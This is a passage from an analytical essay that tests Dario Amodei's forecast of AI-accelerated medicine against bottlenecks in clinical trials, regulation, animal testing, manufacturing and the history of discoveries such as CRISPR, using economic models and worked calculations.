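A patient waiting for one particular drug gains nothing, but patients as a whole get five times as many drugs from the same number of attempts. Success rates therefore matter a great deal for Amodei's forecast, which is about total medical progress. The cost per approved drug would fall by less than a factor of five, because most failed drugs drop out before Phase III, the most expensive phase.

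The seven years limit how often researchers can learn from a trial and try again. Amodei thinks that new treatments will need "a few tries". A decade has room for ten tries that take a year each, but only one that takes seven years. Teslo wants many more short early trials because they allow more rounds. They also supply data on people, and she doubts that AI trained mostly on data from cells and animals could ever predict trial results with near certainty.

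Trials of drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, remain slow and expensive even though researchers can predict fairly well which drugs will work. They test the drugs on rats whose ovaries have been removed, and the results carry over to people unusually well. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Each trial still follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Perfect prediction would let companies avoid only the 16% of these trials that now fail.

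Teslo blames the cost of the trials for the lack of new drugs. Cost is probably only part of the reason, because osteoporosis patients can take cheap generic drugs that work fairly well, which reduces what a new one could earn. She has better evidence from cancer. Eric Budish and colleagues found in 2015 that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumors. Regulators accept early signs of benefit in about 92% of blood cancer approvals but only about half of solid tumor approvals, so blood cancer trials are shorter. Budish and colleagues estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%.

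### Drugs that work much better

Amodei's argument depends on a third quantity, the size of a drug's effect, and this one does shorten trials. Suppose that researchers compare a new drug with the current treatment by counting fractures. They want a 90% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If h is the risk with the new drug divided by the risk with the old one, the statistician David Schoenfeld showed that they need roughly this many fractures across two equal groups:

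Number of fractures = 42 / (ln h)²

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical trial with 12,000 participants, in which 1% of those on the old treatment break a bone each year.

| Reduction in risk | Fractures needed | Time to observe them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 844 | 7.8 years |
| 30% | 330 | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 87 | 1 year |
| 80% | 16 | Under 3 months |

A trial of a drug that halves the risk takes about an eighth as long as a trial of one that cuts it by a fifth. This supports Amodei's claim that weak drugs are a large part of why trials are slow. It also means that Teslo's argument is strongest against an AI that only identifies effective drugs more reliably. An AI that found drugs with much larger effects would also shorten the trials.

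A trial that ends after three months cannot reveal a side effect that appears in the third year, and bones need time to respond to treatment. Teslo mentions that researchers can already stop a trial early if a drug works overwhelmingly well, but she does not think this would shorten development in general. Aging is the hardest case, since it may take decades to show that a drug extends healthy life.

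Researchers could avoid some of the waiting by measuring a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, bone density can stand in for fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept this substitute, and attributes the delay to institutional problems rather than the science. The trial data was scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for a measure that every competitor could then use, and the approval process was long and unclear.

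Paperwork also takes a lot of time. Marty Makary, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has said that almost half the time between a Phase I trial and an application for approval is "dead time". If that period lasts seven years, removing all the dead time would still leave between three and four, so reaching Amodei's one year would also require shorter trials. Swissinfo reports that 80% of trials have significant delays in enrolling patients. In April 2026 the FDA announced a pilot program to test whether AI can make early trials more efficient.

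Australia has cut the delay by changing its rules, which required no new science. An ethics committee at an accredited institution reviews most early trials there, and the researchers then only have to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a study. US researchers usually need both an ethics review and clearance from the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian sites start dosing patients about twice as fast, though her source is informal interviews with people in the industry. The magazine Persuasion reports that the Australian system has not led to more safety problems over 30 years, and that American lawmakers have begun trying to copy it.

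### Eroom's law

In the July essay *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues more broadly that progress in medicine has long depended on something other than knowledge. Her main evidence is Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, an eightyfold fall after inflation. Scientific tools improved enormously over the same period. Teslo argues that if scientific progress is a rough proxy for intelligence, more intelligence did not lead to more drugs per dollar.

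The proxy is very rough, though, because many of the new tools let researchers test more candidates but not predict any better which would work in people. Scannell and Jim Bosley examined this difference in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). A simple version of their argument uses r, the correlation between a drug's score in a laboratory model and its real value to patients. If a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score, the winner's expected value, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is r times the expected highest of N random draws from a bell curve. That highest draw averages 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000.

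| Correlation (r) | Candidates tested | Expected value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.62 |

Raising the correlation by 0.1 does more here than testing ten times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley found in their own model that, when good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number tested. They suggested that a shortage of laboratory models that predict human results may be the main limit on productivity.

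This explains how research could become faster and less productive at the same time, but it supports Teslo's argument less than Eroom's law seems to. Finding a better model is a scientific problem, and more intelligence should help, perhaps enough to replace some animal studies. But researchers can only learn how well a model predicts human results by comparing its predictions with those results, so they still need trials.

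The decline in drug research productivity has stopped in the last decade or so. Teslo attributes this to companies getting better at predicting which drugs will work, partly by using genetics, and to their shift towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence because patients have few alternatives. The first reason supports Amodei's argument and the second supports Teslo's, but she does not estimate how much each contributed.

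Teslo's strongest example is a baby known as KJ, whose doctors treated his genetic disease in 2025 with a gene-editing therapy made only for him. The scientists who made it know how to do the same for other children, but she reports that high manufacturing costs, due partly to regulation, make this difficult. She also argues that faster trials help explain why Chinese companies now account for more than half of large Western drugmakers' licensing deals, up from almost none a decade ago. That case is harder to interpret because China's investment in biotechnology also grew greatly over that decade.

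### What the COVID vaccines shortened

The COVID vaccines are Amodei's best evidence that trials can go faster. He says that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months. Moderna's took that long to go from the first trial injection, in March 2020, to emergency authorization that December, and full approval came later. The table shows where Moderna and Pfizer (with its German partner BioNTech) saved time.

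| Step | What happened in 2020 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Moderna settled on its design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome | Years of earlier research on mRNA and related viruses |
| Trial phases | Companies overlapped phases that they usually run one after another | Governments and companies accepted the financial risk |
| Counting infections | Companies had enough cases about four months into their final trials | Tens of thousands of volunteers and a fast-spreading virus |
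| Manufacturing | Factories made doses before the results were in | Governments paid or promised to buy in advance |
| Review | The FDA decided within about three weeks of each application | The agency gave the vaccines priority |

The vaccine design took two days, and authorization came 340 days after that, so a better designer could have saved almost no time. Money, political priority and the epidemic itself accounted for most of the time saved. Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. The vaccine's effect was very large, as Amodei's argument requires, but the infections also came quickly because of the epidemic, which would not happen in an osteoporosis trial.

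Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the vaccines in about two months. The FDA wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their last dose, and the second dose came three or four weeks after the first. Meeting his target would have meant accepting less safety data and either skipping the large trials or deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. A government could allow that, and Amodei may be right that it would have saved lives, but greater intelligence alone would not settle which risks are acceptable.

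Distributing a treatment after approval also takes time. Amodei told Patel that it took a year and a half to get the vaccine out to everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first polio vaccine. He worries most about poor countries, where patients cannot pay enough to attract sellers.

### Whether AI could change the rules

If regulation slows progress, a sufficiently capable AI might overcome it by persuading people to change the rules. Teslo opens her July essay with a dinner at which a guest from an AI laboratory told her that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and that it already beat professional debaters on benchmarks.

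There is good evidence for the narrower claim. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donations are stronger evidence than survey opinions because giving money costs people something.

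But a donation is a small decision that one person can make alone, whereas reforming clinical trials takes agreement from legislators, regulators, hospitals and companies, some of whom benefit from the current rules. People can also avoid a message more easily in ordinary life than in an experiment. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* argues that people will discount what AI tells them when they disagree with it, as they already do with politicians and news media they distrust.

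A rough calculation shows why it matters how many bodies must agree to a reform. If five must agree, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, the reform has about a 3% chance of passing. If AI raised each body's chance to 90%, the reform would have a 59% chance. But if one body had a strong interest in refusing, and only a 5% chance of agreeing, the reform's chance would fall back to about 3%, and it could not exceed 5% even if AI persuaded the other four.

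Amodei relies more on profit than on persuasion to get new drugs past regulators. He expects AI to find so many drugs that the approval process "will get jammed up", and he wants regulators to relax rules designed for drugs that barely work. But he told Patel that in rich countries it is hard for regulators to stop a product that is clearly the best available and very profitable. His example is the sale of advanced chips to China, which continues although he thinks the case against it is clear. Teslo's favorite comparison, housing in London, is a counterexample. New homes there would be very profitable, and builders have known how to build them for centuries, but planning rules and local opposition still stop them. Profit is also a weak incentive for a treatment like baby KJ's, which has only one customer.

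Persuasion also poses a difficulty for Amodei's framework, in which an aligned AI respects people's choices. The AI could change people's minds with true and relevant arguments and stay within that limit, but exploiting their weaknesses would violate his condition that AI find ways past human limits only within ethical bounds. His forecast therefore cannot rely freely on an ability to persuade anyone of anything.

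A more modest possibility is that AI helps institutions make better decisions. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall published by Free Systems, describes tools that would help citizens and their representatives understand tradeoffs, contest power and act more effectively, rather than a system that "magically solves politics". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 451* (2026) that political superintelligence would be "only as valuable as its interfaces with people and institutions". In the osteoporosis case, an AI could have estimated what each company stood to gain from pooling its bone density data and drafted the agreement, but the companies would still have had to sign it.

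## How constraints loosen over time

A trial that measures bone density instead of waiting for fractures still needs patients, but for much less time. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many other limits over time, but he gives only examples, not a model of how this happens. Economists have such models, because ordinary businesses also take time to adapt when something becomes scarce or cheap.

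### Short-run and long-run responses

If the price of fuel rises by 10% and stays there, drivers use about 2.5% less within a year and about 6% less after about five years, according to a 2004 review by Phil Goodwin, Joyce Dargay and Mark Hanly. In the first year most people can only drive less, but later they can buy a smaller car or move closer to work. In 1947 the economist Paul Samuelson named this pattern the Le Chatelier principle. It holds that people respond at least as strongly to a change when they can adjust more things.

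The proof compares two households that make the same journeys. One has to keep its present car, and the other can choose any car. Each household's lowest possible travel cost can be plotted as a curve against the price of fuel. If the present car is the best choice at today's price, the two curves touch at that price. Everywhere else, the curve for the household with a choice lies on or below the other, so it must bend down at least as sharply where they touch. The slope of each curve is the amount of fuel the household buys, so as the price rises from today's level, fuel use falls at least as fast in the household that can change cars.

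The principle suggests that σ for AI is higher over ten years than over one. A laboratory that suddenly has unlimited expert advice can at first only make better use of its existing equipment. Within a year it can buy different instruments, and within a decade it can put up a different building, retrain its staff and ask regulators for different rules. But Samuelson's proof covers only small changes. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1996 that the principle extends to large changes if the inputs remain complements throughout, or substitutes throughout, but nobody knows whether this condition holds for a thousandfold increase in intelligence. We also can't infer from the principle how much stronger the long-run response will be.

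### Jones's model of techniques

In 2005 Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones) gave a reason why the difference could be large. He separated what a producer can do with one technique from what it can do by changing techniques. For example, a laboratory might have 100 days of machine time a month and three techniques for getting the same kind of result. Each technique needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so σ is 0 until the laboratory switches techniques.

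| Technique | Machine-days per result | Thinking-days per result | Results a month with 100 thinking-days | Results a month with 10,000 thinking-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 1/2 | 4 | 25 | 200 |
| C | 1/4 | 16 | 6 | 400 |

While thinking is scarce, technique A is the best choice. If AI raises the supply to 10,000 thinking-days, a laboratory gains nothing by staying with A, but it gets four times as many results from the same machines if it switches to C.

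Jones treated techniques as ideas that researchers discover at random, and assumed that better ones become rarer at a constant rate (a Pareto distribution). Suppose techniques that need half the machine time are 16 times rarer, those that need half the thinking are 4 times rarer, and the two kinds of saving are independent. Halving the machine time is then as rare as halving the thinking twice. Researchers can therefore usually find a technique that halves the machine time if they accept four times as much thinking, which is the pattern in the table. If the pattern never ends, the laboratory's long-run output is a Cobb-Douglas function:

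Results = (machine-days)^(2/3) × (thinking-days)^(1/3)

Each technique has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0, but the laboratory as a whole has a σ of 1, so its output has no ceiling. More thinking also leads to more techniques. A technique that needs half as much of both inputs is 64 times rarer, so researchers who try 64 times as many ideas can expect to find one and double their output again.

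Jones designed the model to explain economies, so applying it to intelligence and laboratory equipment is an extrapolation. Studies of short periods tend to find that capital and labor are complements, yet over most of the twentieth century labor's share of income stayed roughly constant while capital per worker rose several-fold, as Cobb-Douglas predicts. Even for capital and labor, the long-run σ need not be exactly 1, and it can be above or below 1 when economists drop the assumption that the two kinds of saving are independent.

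The model also assumes that there is always an undiscovered technique that needs less machine time than the best one known. If every possible technique needed at least a quarter of a machine-day, the laboratory would never get more than 400 results a month, however long it searched. Some work probably has such a minimum. For example, nobody can find out in a week whether a drug is safe to take for a year without other evidence that can substitute for a year of observation.

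### Why productivity can dip before it rises

A laboratory that knows technique C exists still has to buy the right machines, retrain people and reorganize the work. These are the complementary investments that Amodei's footnote on general purpose technologies refers to.

Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story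 buildings. Few owners wanted to abandon a sound building to do this. Electric motors reached about half of factory power by around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s, far faster than in the previous two decades.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this kind of investment also distorts the statistics. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around a new technology. Measured output falls to 90 because national accounts mostly don't count a better process as output, so measured productivity drops by 10% even though everyone is still doing useful work. If the redesign later lets 100 workers make 120 units, measured productivity jumps, and the statistics now overstate the improvement because they leave out the investment that made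 it possible. After correcting for these hidden investments in the case of computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures.

Computers followed a similar course to electricity. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US labor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade.

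These delays lasted decades, while Amodei's forecast covers five to ten years. He could reasonably reply that AI would do much of the redesign itself, since planning a new factory layout or a training course is intellectual work. But AI would not help owners who are unwilling to give up a good building. Because of the J-curve, flat productivity figures in the first years of powerful AI would be weak evidence against his forecast.

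### Replacing animal studies

Amodei suggests that AI might find a way to avoid slow experiments on live animals. The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, from April 2025, already aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. Companies would instead use computer models, organoids (clumps of human cells that organize themselves like a small organ) and organs-on-chips, which keep human cells alive under conditions like those in the body. One liver chip identified 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers.

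The FDA began with monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins that bind to one target in the body. A typical program uses 144 monkeys or other primates at up to $50,000 each. That comes to at most $7.2 million, or about 1% of the $650 million to $750 million cost of developing such a drug. In draft guidance from December 2025, the FDA accepted three-month primate studies in place of six-month ones if companies add a risk assessment based on other evidence. Development can take nine years, so the three months saved are less than 3% of the total. The saving may be even smaller because companies often run long animal studies alongside early human trials.

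The FDA's first-year report, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), rates all eight of the agency's goals as achieved or exceeded. The agency has more than 16 new methods under review. But a shared database of toxicity results, one of the goals marked as achieved, still lacks the data-sharing agreements it needs. The first AI tool the FDA approved for drug development helps pathologists score liver biopsies from human trials, so it does not replace an animal test. Validated alternatives to animal tests exist for skin allergies and for impurities that cause mutations, but not for harm from long-term use or harm to a developing fetus.

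Changing the law has been the easier part. Congress explicitly allowed non-animal methods in late 2022, and in September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. The rule does not change the standard of evidence. If the FDA receives significant objections, it will withdraw the rule and start a slower procedure.

People with opposite interests agree that replacements for animal tests are not ready. Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing* (2026) quotes Steven Bulera of Charles River Laboratories, which sells animal studies, calling the transition "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Vanda Pharmaceuticals, which wants faster change, complained that the FDA's March 2026 guidance gives no clear example of a method that fully replaces an animal test. In Technology Networks' *Experts Urge Caution as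 FDA Moves Away From Animal Testing*, the legal scholar Sara Gerke points out that nobody has run studies showing that the new methods are at least as good as the old ones. She suggests that companies could run both kinds of test in parallel until they have enough data. That would be sensible, but during that period the new methods would add work without saving time.

The FDA often says that over 90% of drugs that look safe in animals never win approval. This shows that animal tests predict poorly, but not that organ chips predict better. To be 95% confident that a chip catches at least 90% of dangerous drugs, researchers would need to test it on 29 drugs known to harm people, and it would have to catch all of them. To be equally confident that it catches at least 99%, they would need 299 such drugs. Computers can't supply these drugs, because researchers identify them from harm to patients.

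In 2006 six healthy volunteers took an antibody called TGN1412, and within minutes their immune systems reacted so violently that several of their organs failed. Monkeys had tolerated doses up to 500 times higher because the antibody's target works differently in them. Researchers then developed tests on human blood and immune cells to predict such reactions, although a 2015 study that the FDA cites found that the whole-blood version would have predicted the TGN1412 reaction poorly. A very capable AI might have suspected the species difference beforehand, and a test on human cells needs no new physics. But until the trial, nobody had a human case to check such a test against.

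### Robots that build robots

The two ways to loosen a limit are to find techniques that need less equipment and to make more equipment. The ceiling on output rises in proportion to the physical input, so it would rise if AI could direct robots and factories that build more robots and factories.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in which constraints might loosen in *The industrial explosion* (2025). In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the whole system of factories could copy itself about once a year with present technology. In the third, machines that build things atom by atom might copy themselves in days or weeks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also concludes from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could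 double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would set.

The one-year figure is plausible for factories but not for the economy as it stands. All the buildings, roads and equipment in the United States are worth about three years of GDP. If the economy spent all its output on more of them, it would grow by about a third a year, minus wear and tear. Industry needs less capital per dollar of output than housing does, and robots can work at night, so factories alone could grow faster.

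Construction time matters more than these estimates suggest. Suppose factories make enough equipment to double in a year if each new machine starts work the moment somebody orders it. If equipment takes T years to build, the machines that start today come from orders placed T years ago, when there were fewer factories to fill them. The growth rate r is then lower:

r = 0.69 × e^(−rT)

| Time from order to operation | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
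|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1,000-fold |
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 200-fold |
| 21 months | 1.9 years | 40-fold |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 10-fold |

The third row uses the time Rapidus took to get from bare ground to its first wafers. Even the expansion in the last row is huge by historical standards, which is the best argument for taking the idea seriously. But the ten years start only when robots can do all the work, and one slow input, such as chips or copper, can hold back the rest. Exploration and permits take up much of the time needed to open a mine.

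A commenter on Amodei's essay expected far more than this. If AI surpassed the best human experts in 2027 and whoever was in charge went as fast as possible, the commenter expected energy production to reach at least ten billion times today's level by 2035. That would take 33 doublings in eight years, or one every three months. Most of the industry would have to be in space, because that much energy production would be about a million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

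Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, has questioned whether robots will soon replace factory workers. He argued in 2025 that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and nobody has collected comparable data. If he is right, Davidson and Hadshar's second stage has to wait for that data. Their first stage does not, because it relies on human hands, but it requires recruiting and training workers. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* suggested using biological robots to avoid supply chains, since fruit flies can double their mass in one to three days. Very fast copying is therefore possible, but the flies depend on food that other organisms have grown, and nobody knows how to make insects that can build factories.

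### Whether there is always a way around

Another commenter on the LessWrong copy of Amodei's essay objected that he gives up too early. For most of his bottlenecks, the commenter could not see how anyone could be confident that they can't be sped up or avoided, when AI would apply "many times more intellectual labor" to them than civilization has spent on any topic.

The premise about quantity holds if powerful AI arrives as Amodei defines it. A million copies that think ten times as fast as people and never stop would do about 44 million researcher-years of thinking a year. The world has roughly nine million full-time researchers across all fields. At 100 times human speed, the same copies would do about 50 years of the world's current research in a year, although many would repeat each other's work. In Jones's model, this means drawing an enormous number of new techniques, and people have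 sampled too few to know where the floors are.

Amodei expects intelligence to find many ways around constraints, and he and the commenter mostly disagree about speed. The reply to the commenter is that somebody has to build each workaround and test it in the physical world before anyone can rely on it. Suppose a project faces ten years of waiting, and an AI thinks of a method that makes the waiting ten times shorter but takes three years to build and test. If the old work continues in the meantime, seven years of waiting remain when the method is ready. The method cuts them to 0.7, so the project takes 3.7 years. Even a method that removed the waiting entirely would take three years to build and test.

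An AI could try to shorten the three years in the same way, but that second workaround would need testing too. It could also try many workarounds at once. If each has a 10% chance of being ready within a year, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one. People rarely have the staff to pursue 20 alternatives, so a large supply of intelligence would help most here. The calculation fails if all 20 depend on the same missing evidence. For example, engineers might design 20 different chips in a month to predict the side effects of taking a drug for ten years. They could check the chips immediately against old drugs, using records of patients who have taken those drugs for that long. For a drug that acts on the body in a new way, no such records exist yet.

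## The argument for a tenfold speed-up in biology

Amodei supports his tenfold estimate for biology with an argument about how the field advances. Amodei starts from a list of advances that includes CRISPR, genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, a technique that makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. Most of them are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. As numbered steps, the argument runs:

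1. About one major discovery of this kind a year drives more than half of all progress in biology.
2. A shortage of talented, creative researchers limits how fast these discoveries come. With many more such people, the rate could be ten times higher or more.
3. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on each other, so researchers can work on them in parallel.
4. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them.
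5. Powerful AI could therefore make them at least ten times as fast, and biology would advance by 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10.

The numbers in the first premise are Amodei's own estimates, and he cites no study for them. He argues at more length for the second premise, giving three signs that talent is the limit: the same few people make these discoveries repeatedly, the discoveries could have come years earlier than they did, and the successful projects were often cheap or overlooked.

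### Repeat discoverers

Some scientists contributed to more than one of the tools on Amodei's list. Karl Deisseroth, Edward Boyden and Feng Zhang developed optogenetics together at Stanford. Deisseroth's laboratory later produced CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent, and Boyden's produced expansion microscopy, which swells a sample so that a microscope can see finer detail. Zhang went on to edit human cells with CRISPR. If 100,000 biologists were all equally likely to make each discovery, the chance that anyone would make two of the next fifty would be about 1%, so equal luck is unlikely to explain this.

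Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck in 2016 by studying citations over whole scientific careers. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which suggests a large role for luck. But some scientists' papers did consistently better than others'. Their model multiplies two numbers:

Citations of a paper = Q × p

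Here p is luck, drawn for each paper from a distribution that is the same for all scientists, and Q is a constant specific to each scientist. As *Author Impact* (2020) explains, researchers estimate Q by averaging the logarithm of citations across a scientist's papers and subtracting the average effect of luck. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same pattern for artists and scientists.

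In this model, a modest advantage in Q makes the biggest successes much more common. Suppose the logarithm of p follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a hit is a paper with 20 times the typical number of citations. A scientist with a Q of 1 writes a hit about once in 730 papers, and one with a Q of 3 about once in 35. If more intelligence raises Q, the model supports Amodei's view that returns to talent are high for major discoveries.

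Whether Q measures talent is less clear. A famous laboratory, good students and plenty of money would also make someone's papers do consistently well, and three repeat discoverers who once worked together could owe their success partly to that shared start. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an improved version of a random model, in which scientists cite a few papers and copy some of their references, could also explain the pattern. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) models careers in which a person's performance can rise for a time, so several hits by one scientist may reflect a good period. Highly cited papers are also only a rough stand-in for tools like CRISPR.

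Amodei also treats skill and slow experiments as rival explanations, although both can be true. Zhang heard a talk about CRISPR in February 2011 and had seen a weak effect in human cells by April. He then spent more than a year testing versions of the components, and submitted his paper in October 2012. He was about as talented as the people Amodei has in mind, but he still spent most of those 20 months getting the method to work in cells.

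### What CRISPR was waiting for

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that could have come earlier. He writes that biologists had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), the fullest account of those years, differs on what people knew and when.

| Date | Step | What it relied on |
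|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A Japanese group notices odd repeats in the DNA of *E. coli* | Sequencing a short stretch of DNA |
| 1993–2000 | Francisco Mojica finds such repeats in 20 microbes | Sequences from many species |
| 2003–2005 | Three groups match the DNA between the repeats to viruses or other invading DNA | Large public sequence databases, or an unusual set of plague samples |
| 2007 | Researchers at the food company Danisco and their partners show that bacteria gain immunity by adding virus DNA between the repeats | Yogurt bacteria and the viruses that attack them |
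| 2008 | Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer show that the system targets DNA and propose using it to edit genomes | The discovery that it was an immune system |
| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jörg Vogel find tracrRNA, a small molecule that the system needs | New machines that sequence all of a microbe's RNA |
| 2012 | Two groups program the cutting protein, Cas9, in a test tube | Knowledge of all the components |
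| 2013 | Zhang's and George Church's groups publish gene editing in human cells | All of the above |

Biologists had seen the CRISPR repeats in the 1980s but did not know they belonged to an immune system. Mojica and others proposed that in 2005, the Danisco group confirmed it in 2007, and a year later researchers proposed using the system to edit genomes. The delay between understanding the system and seeing its use was therefore one to three years, whereas Amodei counts 25.

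Much of the earlier delay came from missing data. In August 2003 Mojica spent a week pasting 4,500 stretches of DNA from between the repeats into a search program. Only 88 resembled any known sequence, and two thirds of those matched viruses or plasmids (small loops of DNA that move between bacteria). His earlier searches had found nothing, but the databases had since grown. *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants* also attributes the long mystery to a lack of sequence data. An AI could have saved Mojica that week by running the searches in minutes.

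A cleverer scientist might not have needed the databases, though. In the Danisco experiment, researchers exposed bacteria to a virus, collected the survivors and read the DNA between their repeats. A laboratory could probably have done that around 1990 if anyone had suspected that the repeats were involved in defense. Biologists were instead guessing that they regulated genes or helped repair DNA. A large group of AI scientists could have tested all of these ideas, including defense, and this is the best case for Amodei's reading of the story. Lander adds that researchers found the repeats, their function and tracrRNA by exploring data with computers, which extra intelligence speeds up more easily than bench work.

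Some of the delay was also institutional, as Amodei's essay suggests. Four journals rejected Mojica's 2005 paper, two of them without sending it to reviewers, and it took 18 months to appear. *Cell* rejected one of the two test-tube papers within six days.

Lander's account has a known bias. Vence reported in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* that the Broad Institute, which Lander directed, was fighting over CRISPR patents at the time and that Lander's article did not disclose this. The dispute is mainly over credit for the last steps, so it affects the dates of the earlier steps much less.

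If the databases were essential, better scientists could have sped up only the ten years after 2003. Cutting those ten years to two would have shortened the 26-year process that began in 1987 to 18 years, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If someone had run the virus experiment in 1990 and the rest had followed by 1995, the speed-up would have been about threefold. Neither is close to tenfold, but Amodei's estimate could still come true if scientists made ten times as many discoveries in parallel, provided that enough discoveries are ready to make.

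### How many discoveries are waiting

Amodei thinks smarter scientists could make hundreds of these discoveries by better connecting what biologists already know. An old tradition in sociology suggests instead that discoveries come soon after they become possible. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 that several people had made independently, such as calculus and the telephone. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on the problem. On this view, talent matters less than timing, and Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine* quotes Merton's remark that the genius is "merely an efficient source of insight".

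CRISPR fits Merton's view well. Three groups published CRISPR's link to invading DNA in 2005, two groups submitted the test-tube result in April and June of 2012, and two submitted gene editing in human cells that October. At each of these points, another brilliant laboratory would mostly have duplicated the result. But few people were working on the repeats before 2003, so Merton's condition about attention was not met. Millions of AI scientists could give attention to every neglected question at once.

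Lists of simultaneous discoveries leave out everything that only one person found, so they cannot show how common simultaneous discovery is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure it. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that another researcher gets there first in about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where scientists deposit nearly every protein structure in one database, about 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays at 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years is 54 to 67%. In one example of such a gap, from the Cold War, the mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians, largely cut off from American ones, had done a lot of work on similar problems.

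These figures support Amodei's claim for ordinary papers. But his argument is about big ideas, and Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that turn out to be big.

The rule used to calculate the chip factory's three-month wait also gives a rough check on "hundreds". In a steady state, the number of discoveries waiting equals the number made each year times the average wait. At one discovery a year, 200 waiting discoveries would mean an average wait of 200 years. CRISPR waited 25 years at most, and if that were typical, about 25 discoveries would be waiting now. Scientists working ten times as fast would make all 25 in under three years, even if one new discovery became possible each year. A stock of 200 would last about 22 years, more than long enough for Amodei's forecast.

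The steady state is a strong assumption. Cheap sequencing may have made new discoveries possible much faster than people have made them, and each new tool makes more possible. The average also leaves out discoveries that powerful AI might make but people never would. So there could be hundreds of discoveries waiting to be made, but the history of CRISPR is weak evidence for that.

### Cheap and overlooked projects

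The history of CRISPR supports Amodei's third sign, that successful projects were often scrappy. Mojica turned to computer searches because his university gave him hardly any money or laboratory space. John van der Oost, who first programmed the system to target a chosen virus, used part of a grant he had won for another subject.

Money could still matter a lot. Suppose biologists run 1,000 small projects with a 1% chance of a major discovery and 10 large ones with a 20% chance. The small projects would produce about ten discoveries and the large ones about two. Most discoveries would come from small projects, even though each large project is 20 times as likely to succeed. Small projects also use things that others paid for. Mojica needed almost nothing except databases that thousands of laboratories had filled, in a field where American government agencies and foundations spend more than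 $40 billion a year. Genome sequencing, which is on Amodei's own list, required public projects costing billions.

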